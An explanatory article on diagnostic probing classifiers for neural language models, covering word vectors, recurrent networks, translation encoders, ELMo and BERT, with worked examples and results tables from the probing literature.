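# Diagnostic Classifier Probing, from Recurrent Networks to Transformer Language Models

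## What a probing classifier is and what it measures

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that predicts a property of a text from the internal vectors of a neural network. The property is usually linguistic, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The network stays frozen, so its weights do not change while the probe trains. Researchers use probes because the vectors are hard to interpret. A language model represents each word as several hundred unlabeled numbers, and a good score on the model's own task does not show what those numbers encode. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces it to studies of word vectors in 2015. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, call the tool a "diagnostic classifier".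 They reasoned that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, an observer should be able to extract it from the network's internal state.

### The networks

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word. Many older language systems treated words as entries in a numbered vocabulary, which didn't capture that "lake" is closer in meaning to "river" than to "tax". In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov and Corrado (2013) presented two methods for learning vectors from raw text, fast enough to process 1.6 billion words in less than a day. One of them, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors; *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives "school" and "university" as an example. But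 a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) also name indifference to word order as an inherent limitation.

Recurrent networks do take account of order. They process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at each word. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, the update is

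hₜ = g(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ the previous hidden state, W and U weights from training, and g a function that keeps each number within bounds. After "The keys to the cabinet" there have been five hidden states, and the fifth depends on all five words. This plain version overwrites its whole state at every step and has trouble learning connections between distant words.

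Gated networks ease that problem by adding to the old content instead of replacing it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a separate memory cell, cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new candidate content c̃ₜ is added. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the information stored in the cell after "keys" is still there when the network reaches the verb. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell and blends the old state with the new candidate: hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ.

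*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with a stack of identical layers. The original encoder has six layers, each of which represents every token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector of 512 numbers. Within a layer, self-attention first gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The important feature for probing is that every layer outputs one vector per token.

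ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, were the first widely probed contextual encoders, which are networks in which a word's vector depends on its sentence. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained ELMo on about 30 million sentences. ELMo combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left LSTM, each with two layers. It produces three vectors per token, one computed before the network uses any context and one from each layer. BERT is a transformer with either 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers or 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

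### Parts of speech and dependency trees

Much of the probing literature asks for one of two kinds of label. A part of speech is the grammatical category of a word, such as noun or verb. A dependency tree records how the words hang together: every word except one, the root, links to the word it depends on, and each link has a name such as "subject". Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Dependency Parsing*, define the structure as a set of directed relations between pairs of words, with no phrases in between. A common source of labels is Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for many languages with 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 relations. *Counting trees* (2025) illustrates the scheme with the sentence "She stayed while I lit the fire", whose root is the main verb "stayed":

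| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | pronoun | stayed | subject |
| stayed | verb | – | root |
| while | subordinating conjunction | lit | clause marker |
| I | pronoun | lit | subject |
| lit | verb | stayed | adverbial clause |
| the | determiner | fire | determiner |
| fire | noun | lit | object |

A verb agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun is closer. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" is nearer to the verb but doesn't affect its form. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. A network that follows the rule "agree with the last noun" would incorrectly choose "is" in this sentence.

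### The procedure

The researcher freezes a trained network, runs labelled text through it, saves the vectors, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The probe must then be scored on text it did not see in training, because a probe with hundreds of inputs can fit chance patterns in its training vectors. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 hidden units. They fed it 1,000 English sentences with five words between subject and verb, and at every word they saved the hidden state, the memory cell and three gates from both layers. They labelled each vector singular or plural to match the sentence's main verb, then trained a separate probe for each of the ten components and tested it on other sentences.

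A toy network with two units is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that its hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is h = (1, 0.5), and that a linear probe for "plural" has weights w = (2, −1) and an offset b = −0.5. The probe multiplies, adds and gets a score:

w·h + b = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1

The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score s into a probability of "plural", here 0.73, so the probe predicts "plural". If "The key to the cabinet" produced the state (0.2, 0.6), the score would be −0.7 and the probability 0.33, and the probe would predict "singular". A straight line divides the plane of possible states into a plural side and a singular side.

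Training moves that line. The correct label for the first state is plural, with a target probability of 1, so the probe's prediction was 0.27 too low. One standard logistic regression update with a step size of 1 adds 0.27 times h to the weights and 0.27 to the offset, which makes them roughly (2.27, −0.87) and −0.23. The probe now gives the same state a probability of 0.83. The state is still (1, 0.5) because the update doesn't change the network.

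Many studies prefer a linear probe like this one. Hupkes and colleagues chose it because they held that a probe should read out what is already present and leave complex computation to the network. Others use an MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers and can draw curved boundaries. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied Basque using a probe with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. One of the main disputes about the method became how much of the resulting score is due to the probe itself.

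### Why a probe is different from fine-tuning

Like probing, fine-tuning starts with a pretrained network and labelled text, but it uses the labels to update the network's weights. When Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for a task, they added a small output layer and updated all the parameters. In the toy example, the error of 0.27 would propagate back through the probe and change the network's weights, so h would no longer be (1, 0.5) the next time the network processed the sentence. A high score after fine-tuning therefore shows what the network can learn to do with those labels, but it doesn't show what the representation contained before.

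A probe is easy to confuse with a classifier trained jointly with its network, since the architecture can look the same. In their main experiment, Linzen and colleagues put a logistic regression classifier on top of an LSTM to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The classifier was not a probe, because they trained it together with the LSTM and the word vectors. The system made errors on fewer than 1% of sentences, which is evidence about what an LSTM can learn under direct supervision. An LSTM that they trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder agreement cases.

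A probe can score higher than a fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model's accuracy is not a reliable upper limit for the probe. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compares the two on classifying questions by type. For the probes, it averages the token vectors at each of a frozen encoder's 12 layers into a single sentence vector. In English, the best probe reached 97.3% and the fine-tuned model 91.8%. In Korean, the probe reached 76.4% and the fine-tuned model 91.1%.

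### Belinkov's framework

Belinkov's review gives these pieces a common notation. The original model f, trained on an original dataset Dₒ, maps an input x to an output ŷ. Its representation of x at layer l is fₗ(x). The probe g maps fₗ(x) to a predicted property ẑ, and is trained and scored on a probing dataset Dₚ of texts labeled for that property. For Giulianelli and colleagues, f is the LSTM, ŷ is the next word, Dₒ is the LSTM's training text, z is the number of the verb, and Dₚ is the set of sentences labeled singular or plural. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still introduces probing of language models in nearly the same terms.

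The performance measure, PERF(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ), depends on the probe g, the model f, the text Dₒ the model was trained on, and the sentences and tags Dₚ the researcher picked for probing. A casual report such as "BERT scores 95% on parts of speech" mentions only the model. Two models with different scores usually differ in both architecture and training text, so comparing their scores does not show which difference caused the gap. To illustrate the difficulty of interpreting a score, Belinkov asks whether an imaginary 87.8 is high or low, a question that cannot be answered without a comparison.

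Probing is also limited to properties z that researchers choose in advance and have labelled data for. The data is often in English and covers categories that linguists had already established. If a network organises language differently, a probe for parts of speech will not reveal how.

### Decodable, used and localised

Researchers have taken a good probe score as evidence that a property can be decoded from the representation, that the network uses the property, and that the network holds it in a particular place. The score can directly support only the first claim, and only when compared with a stated baseline. The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. In the corpus of Linzen and colleagues, 32% of the subjects were plural, so a probe that always answered "singular" would be right 68% of the time. Other baselines train the same probe on simpler inputs or on a network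 with random weights. A control task, which gives word types random labels, tests how much the probe can memorise. In the 2025 study of questions, the best probe for Arabic scored 85.7%, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts and no neural network scored 97.4%. The encoder had made the question type no easier to predict than the word counts did.

A low score is also hard to interpret. It shows only that a particular probe, trained on a particular amount of data, failed to extract the information. A linear probe would fail on a network whose plural states lie on both sides of its singular ones, though an MLP probe might separate them easily. Belinkov quotes several early papers that nevertheless took a low score as a sign that the information was absent, or at least not usable.

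The probe g does not show whether the network f uses the property, because f finished training before g existed and g is trained without reference to what f does next. In the toy network, for example, the choice between "are" and "is" could depend on the score 1 × h₁ + 2 × h₂, which is 2 for the state (1, 0.5). Moving the state along the original probe's weights to (2, 0) raises the probe's probability of "plural" from 0.73 to 0.97 but leaves the network's score at 2. The probe's weights therefore give a direction that predicts number but does not affect the network's choice of verb.

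To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene by changing the representation and observing the output. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the LSTM's state just after the subject, in the direction that brought their probes' predictions closer to the correct label. The share of sentences in which the model preferred the right verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. Belinkov reports that researchers have since run erasure experiments, which remove a property instead of strengthening it, and found that some properties that probes predict well can be removed with little effect on the model's performance.

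A network's errors provide weaker evidence. In the Basque study, an LSTM had to restore missing word endings. On words where it chose the wrong case ending, a probe could still predict number with 74.7% accuracy. This suggests that the state can contain information that doesn't reach the output. But Basque case endings also mark number, so some of the wrong endings may have had the right number.

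A property is localised if the network computes or holds it in particular layers or units. One probe on one vector cannot establish this. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a probe for sentence length will do equally well whether a single unit acts as a counter or many units track the length together. Comparing probes across layers helps somewhat. On sentences that the LSTM got right, Giulianelli and colleagues decoded grammatical number with an average accuracy of 74% from the lower layer's hidden state and 90% from the upper layer's, against a chance level of 50%. Number is therefore easier to extract from the upper layer, but it can be decoded from both, and the upper layer may only be passing on what the lower one computed in a form that is easier to decode.

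Within a layer, researchers can rank units by the weights a probe gives them. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) retrains the probe on the top-ranked units, adding more until it performs nearly as well as a probe trained on the whole network. This identifies a small set of units that is enough for the probe, but the ranking cannot rule out that the remaining units also carry the same information. To show that the network relies on one place, researchers need to intervene only there and show that changes of similar size elsewhere leave the output unchanged.

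## Probing word vectors and recurrent networks

The earliest probes took a word's fixed vector as input, so there were no layers or hidden states to compare. In 2015 most evaluations of such vectors tested how well they captured similarities between English words, which left open whether they also contained grammatical or factual information.

### Word vectors

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear probes to predict seven properties: part of speech, gender, case, number, tense, the word's dependency relation, and the part of speech of the word it depends on. The experiments covered seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, and the probe received only one word's vector. This limits the possible score because a word like "put" can be present or past but always has the same vector, so the probe must always give it the same label. Köhn estimated an upper bound by giving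 each word its most frequent label from the training data, and used the most common label overall as the baseline. The better vectors came close to the upper bound on all seven properties.

Skip-gram vectors with 200 dimensions averaged about 81% across the tasks. A variant that takes a word's context from a dependency tree instead of from its neighbours averaged about 82%. When Köhn cut the vectors to ten dimensions, the variant lost 8 points and skip-gram lost 23. But the trees came from an automatic parser, so the variant received syntactic information that skip-gram had to learn from raw text.

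Köhn preferred a linear probe partly because its accuracy reveals something about the shape of the vector space. The probe has one linear function per class and chooses the class whose function is largest. Suppose that it classifies the vectors x and y as nouns. Any point between them is z = (1 − λ)x + λy, with λ between 0 and 1, and because the functions are linear,

f_noun(z) = (1 − λ)f_noun(x) + λf_noun(y)

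If a linear probe's noun function scores higher than the function for every other class at two points x and y, it also does so at any point z between them. The vectors the probe labels as nouns therefore lie in a single convex region. A probe on skip-gram vectors reached 94.4% on part of speech. Köhn compares this with results from Bansal and colleagues, who sorted skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters without using labels and then matched each cluster to a part of speech. Their method gave 81.1% or 85.8%, depending on how many neighbouring words the training used. Köhn suggests that the clustering lost information that the vectors still contained.

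Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts instead of grammar. They trained logistic regression on skip-gram vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities to predict entries in Freebase, an online database, such as a country's population or its membership of the World Bank. None of the test countries appeared in the probe's training data. The probe was right 90% of the time on yes/no attributes of countries, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer and 96% for a model that received the Freebase entries themselves as input. For numeric attributes, they measured how far a country's predicted rank was from its correct rank among all countries. The average error was 22% of the list's length for the probe, 35% for the baseline and 14% for the model with the Freebase entries.

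A probe can succeed for an indirect reason. The probe's error on international calling codes was only 12%, although the codes look arbitrary. The codes follow geography, with those beginning with 2 belonging to Africa and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. Latitude and longitude were the easiest numeric attributes to predict, with an error of 7%. The probe did slightly worse than the baseline (26% against 23%) on the International Organization for Standardization's numeric country codes, which are roughly alphabetical. So the probe could probably decode the calling codes only because the vectors contain information about location. The same problem affects grammatical probes, since grammatical properties correlate with one another and with particular words.

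### Probes at every layer of an image classifier

The current use of the word "probe" owes much to work on vision. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied convolutional networks, which turn an image into successive layers of features and then choose a class with a linear classifier. They attached a linear classifier to each intermediate layer and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer alone. These probes left the network unchanged, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once.

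Alain and Bengio also probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe's error fell from 99% on the input image to 94% after the first block of layers they tested and 31% after the sixteenth, rising only once along the way, by one point. But the probes' inputs differed in size. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of features to a single number, so the probe on the input image received three numbers and the one on the last block received 2,048. This difference could explain part of the improvement but not all of it, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

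The improvement seems to conflict with a basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality. If Z is computed only from Y, and Y only from X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Each layer is computed from the layer before it, so a later layer can't contain more information about the image's class than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio resolve the conflict by distinguishing the amount of information from how convenient it is to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw computer code of the same image. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could only recognise the lion in time from the photograph. A rising probe score therefore means that a linear classifier can extract the class more easily, which is compatible with the network losing information at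 every layer.

They also probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, even though the weights were still random. Random transformations can make data easier to separate by spreading it out, so a good score at some layer does not by itself show that the network learned anything there. Low scores were useful in another experiment, on a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

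Alain and Bengio considered probes with hidden layers but decided it was too early to use them. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false optimum, but training an MLP probe can. They also noted that probes could use labels other than the network's own classes, as language researchers later did. *Understanding intermediate layers* placed a probe after each layer, and researchers later used this layout to compare layers in recurrent language networks. *LPASS* (2025) describes a linear probe after each layer as the typical arrangement for large language models. The change of labels affects how to interpret the results, because training pushes an image classifier's last layer to separate the classes linearly, but nothing in a language model's training directly pushes any layer to separate nouns from verbs.

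### Translation encoders

A sentence encoder compresses a whole sentence into a vector. In the recurrent translation systems of the time, an encoder processed the source sentence and a decoder produced the translation from the encoder's output. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) asked whether such an encoder learns the syntax of the source language even though the system trains on sentences without parse trees. They tested local and global syntax separately and found that the encoder had learned some kinds of syntactic structure but missed others.

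Two of Shi and colleagues' tasks became standard through Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. In one, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb. In the other, it predicts the sequence of phrases just below the top of the parse tree, such as an adverb phrase followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. This task has one class for each of the 19 most common sequences and a twentieth for everything else. Shi and colleagues used logistic regression as the probe. Conneau and colleagues could not tell whether Shi and colleagues had kept the verbs in the training and test data separate. If "said" occurs in both, a probe can memorise that sentences containing "said" are past tense, and its score on the test sentences would show only that it can recognise the word.

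*Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared recurrent translation encoders with a conventional parser that uses grammar rules weighted by probability. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on sentences that the encoders got wrong. This suggests a limit on the kinds of syntax that recurrent networks learn, although the parser had the advantage of explicit rules.

### Length, content and order

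In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed for simpler properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains, and their order. They compared two kinds of sentence vector. One is the average of the skip-gram vectors of the sentence's words. The other comes from an LSTM autoencoder, whose encoder turns the sentence into a vector and whose decoder is trained to reproduce the sentence from that vector.

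The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. For length, it predicted which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into. For content, it received the sentence vector and a word's vector and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. For order, it received the sentence vector and the vectors of two of the sentence's words and predicted which word came first. The training examples came from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and the test examples from 25,000 others. The encoders had deliberately been trained on these sentences too, so that they were tested on favourable material.

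Classifiers trained on the LSTM vectors predicted sentence length with 82% to 87% accuracy once the vectors were large enough, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common length range. With 1,000 numbers per vector, they predicted word order with 91% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers trained on the averaged vectors reached 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order. The order result was surprising because an average is the same whatever order the words come in.

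To explain the result on word order, Adi and colleagues retrained the probe on the two word vectors without the sentence vector. Accuracy with the averaged vectors fell by only about 3 points, so the probe had mostly learned that certain words tend to come before others in English, as "the" tends to come before a noun. The LSTM results dropped sharply without the sentence vector, so the LSTM encoded the order of the particular sentence. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy with the averaged vectors fell to chance.

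The probe could estimate a sentence's length from the size of its averaged word vector, even though averaging seems to discard length. Replacing every word with a random one reduced accuracy only slightly, so the probe was not relying on words that are typical of long sentences. The coordinates of word vectors are scattered around zero and partly cancel out when averaged. If the vectors were independent with a mean of zero, the size of the average would shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n words, so the average of 24 words would be about half as large as the average of 6.

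Shuffling the words also affected the encoders differently. The autoencoder's vectors gave similar results for shuffled and normal sentences on all three tasks, but the decoder's reproductions fell from 32.5 to 8.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text. Adi and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge specific to English was in the decoder, which researchers usually discard when they want sentence vectors. An encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences dropped from 82.1% to 68.2% accuracy on length when the words were shuffled. The two encoders had scored almost equally on length with normal sentences, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

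### Ten tasks and an untrained encoder

Conneau and colleagues extended the method to ten tasks in which the probe receives only a single sentence vector. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They also removed some of the easier ways to score well. In the tense and number tasks, no target word occurs in both the training and test data. For the tree depth task, they sampled sentences so that depth was no longer correlated with length. In another task, the probe must detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another. They matched the frequency of the word pairs created by the replacement to that of the original pairs, so that a rare pair would not reveal the change.

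The table gives accuracies in percent for one architecture, an LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each coordinate. The translation encoder learned to translate English into French. The untrained encoder has random recurrent weights but still receives pretrained word vectors as input.

| Task | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
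|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Two adjacent words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Phrases at the top of the tree | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
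| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| One noun or verb replaced or not | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses swapped or not | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

A probe on the translation encoder predicts the tense of the main verb with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. But the trained encoder scores only 0.3 points higher than a random network, and averaged word vectors do almost as well. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe can succeed without any information about which verb is the main one. The evidence that the encoder learned syntax is stronger for the phrases at the top of the syntax tree, where training added 10 points, and for whether the object is singular or plural, where it added 7.

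The result for replaced words is harder to explain. Averaged vectors are barely better than chance, while the untrained encoder scores 73.3% and training does not improve on that. Multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix does leave traces of each word's position, but Conneau and colleagues point out that position should not help, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, and they do not explain the result. Their untrained convolutional encoder scored 47.5% on the phrases at the top of the tree, far below the untrained LSTM's 71.8%, so an untrained baseline is only informative if it has the same architecture as the trained network.

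Training can also lower a score. The translation encoder scored 30 points lower than the random one at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, and an autoencoder with the same architecture scored only 17.5%. An autoencoder has to reproduce the words of its input, so its vector probably still contains them. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores this information in a form too complex for their probe to extract easily.

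The labels are another limitation, because most of the syntactic ones came from an automatic parser. A linguist checked 200 sentences for each task and found that, on the subject-number task, the parser had correctly labeled the subject as singular or plural in 88% of them. An encoder trained to output the parser's trees still scored 95.1% on that task, which Conneau and colleagues attribute to the encoder having learned the parser's mistakes.

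They also compared the probe scores with performance on practical tasks such as judging sentiment or similarity of meaning. The word identification score correlated positively with performance on all of these tasks. Training on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) produced the best sentence vectors for practical use, but those vectors did worse than the ones from translation on most of the grammatical probes. Representations from which syntax was easier to decode were therefore not generally more useful.

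### Nested arithmetic in a recurrent network

Probing a network's final sentence vector shows what information can be decoded from it, but not how the network computed it. Hupkes and colleagues used probes to decide between two accounts of the intermediate steps. They used an artificial language of arithmetic expressions, made up of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets, in which the value of every partial expression is known exactly. Like natural language, it has nested structure, but it has no ambiguity or irregular forms.

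They trained 20 GRUs with 15 hidden units each. Each GRU received an expression one symbol at a time, with brackets as separate symbols, and a linear output layer predicted the answer from the final state. The training data had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also did well on lengths missing from the training data, including nine numbers, although the error grew with length. The analysis focused on the best GRU.

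Inspecting single units gave only hints. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the expression required a switch between adding and subtracting, but the output layer hardly used one of those two. This method would also miss any quantity the network spreads over several units. The researchers therefore wrote down two procedures that would solve the expressions and worked out which values each would have to store.

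In the recursive strategy, the network computes the value of each bracket before combining it with what came earlier. At an opening bracket, it stores the current result and the pending operator, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and combines them with the value of the bracket. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It needs no stored results, but it must track a mode, which is either add or subtract. A minus sign sets the mode to the opposite of the one that applied outside the current bracket, and a closing bracket restores the earlier mode.

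The expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) shows the difference:

| Symbol | Recursive value | Cumulative value | Cumulative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | add |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | add |
| − | 5 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | subtract |
| − | 2 | 3 | add |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | add |
| ) | −1 | 6 | subtract |
| + | −1 | 6 | subtract |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | subtract |
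| ) | −1 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | −1 | add |

After the 3, the recursive strategy has the value of the innermost bracket, 2 − 3 = −1. The cumulative strategy has 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because subtracting a bracket that contains "minus 3" means adding 3. Both end with the correct answer, −1, so the network's output can't distinguish them, but its hidden states might.

Hupkes and colleagues trained three linear probes to predict the recursive value, the cumulative value, and the mode from the hidden state at each symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the cumulative probe's predictions correlated with the correct sequence at r = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The recursive probe reached 0.52. The mode probe was at least 98% accurate for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% accurate for those with nine.

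The recursive probe's 0.52 is well above zero, but it is weak evidence that the GRU also follows the recursive strategy. The two sequences have the same value at five of the 13 symbols in the example, so a recursive probe would have some success even on a network that tracked only the running total.

The cumulative account doesn't fit all the results. The probes for it did very well on left-branching expressions, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) − 7), and poorly on right-branching ones, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))). Under the cumulative strategy, left-branching expressions should be harder, if there is any difference, because the network has to restore an earlier mode after each closing bracket. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come at the end, when there are no numbers left to add or subtract. The GRU's answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the probes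 may have failed there because the network had not computed the correct totals. In that case, the misfit reflects the network's errors as well as a flaw in the hypothesis.

The correct running total jumps at each number and stays constant across brackets and operators, but the probe's predicted value changed smoothly at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU follows something like the cumulative strategy but integrates information more gradually than the written procedure does.

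Comparing two hypotheses in this way gives stronger evidence than a single accuracy figure. Both value probes are linear and use the same hidden states and number of training examples, so the power of the probe is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.95 against 0.52. However, the method only ranks the strategies that researchers think of. A third procedure with nearly the same running totals would fit about as well, and the right-branching results suggest that a better description exists.

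The correlation also doesn't show that the network uses the running total. At the last symbol, the total is the answer, which the output layer computes from the hidden state. Before then, the total could be decodable from quantities that the GRU combines in some other way. Unlike Giulianelli and colleagues, who altered their LSTM's states, Hupkes and colleagues did not alter the GRU's. A direct test in the example would change the state after the 3 so that the probe gives 8 instead of 6, and then let the network continue. If the GRU uses that value, its final answer should rise by 2, from −1 to 1.

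## Probing words, word pairs and parse trees in ELMo and BERT

The encoders that Conneau and colleagues probed compress a sentence into one vector, so a good score can't show which word's representation the information came from. ELMo and BERT output one vector per token at every layer. In a 12-layer BERT, a ten-token sentence gives 120 vectors. From these, the researcher can give the probe the vector of one word, the vectors of one or two phrases, or the vectors of every pair of words in the sentence. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, but linguistic labels apply to whole words, so researchers first have to combine the pieces, for example by averaging their vectors.

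### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which puts many kinds of annotation into one format. Each example has a label and one or two spans (runs of consecutive tokens). For parts of speech, the span is a single word. For semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, the first span might be "eat" and the second "strawberry ice cream", and the label is the role of the thing eaten.

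The probe combines the vectors in each span into one vector, using a learned weighted average. It then joins the two span vectors and passes them to a small MLP, which gives a probability for each possible label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. For example, to label "Atmosphere" as the subject of "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe can use only the vectors of those two words.

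To measure what context adds, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-independent word vectors and compared the scores. The table gives F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicts.

| Task | ELMo, words only | ELMo | BERT-large, words only | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
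| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency relation | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Same person or thing (coreference) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, difficult pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
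| Relation between two entities, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mostly with syntax and much less with meaning. ELMo's results on semantic roles fit this pattern, since context added 19 points on core roles such as agent and patient, which are closely tied to syntax, but only 9 on roles such as purpose and cause. The pattern is weaker for BERT-large, which gained about as much on ordinary coreference (15.7 points) as on dependency relations (15.2). Its gain on difficult pronouns is uncertain because results ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s across runs.

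Relations between entities are another apparent exception, with a gain of 22 points for ELMo, but many of these examples contain a giveaway word such as "caused". A probe given static vectors plus an unordered list of the sentence's words recovered more than 70% of the gain. A contextual vector can therefore raise a score just by carrying information about which other words are present.

Tenney and colleagues used two further baselines to separate what ELMo learned from what any network of its kind would provide. In the first, they kept the word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. This untrained baseline beat the static vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement. In the second, they gave the probe the static vectors of each word's neighbours. Averaged over tasks, one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between static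 vectors and ELMo, and two on each side closed 79%. With two on each side, the probe matched ELMo at identifying phrase types, so ELMo's 15-point gain on that task comes mostly from local information.

The dependency results, sorted by distance, are evidence that ELMo encodes long-range information. ELMo's score fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words with eight tokens between them, while the scores of the untrained network and the neighbour baselines fell rapidly.

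Researchers also have to decide which layers to use. For BERT, a weighted average of all the layers scored 1 to 3 points higher on average than the top layer concatenated with the input vectors. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to relevant information in the middle layers. A later study, described in the 2021 review *Schrödinger's Tree*, reported that BERT's layers progress from words to syntax to meaning.

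### Linear probes on words and pairs

The probe in edge probing is an MLP, so a linear probe might have done much worse. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tested linear probes on seventeen tasks, using individual words or pairs of words. On the ten datasets that allowed comparison with earlier systems, the average score was 59.9 for static vectors, 81.6 for ELMo and 85.1 for BERT-large, each at its best layer. The best earlier systems without pretrained contextual vectors averaged 83.4.

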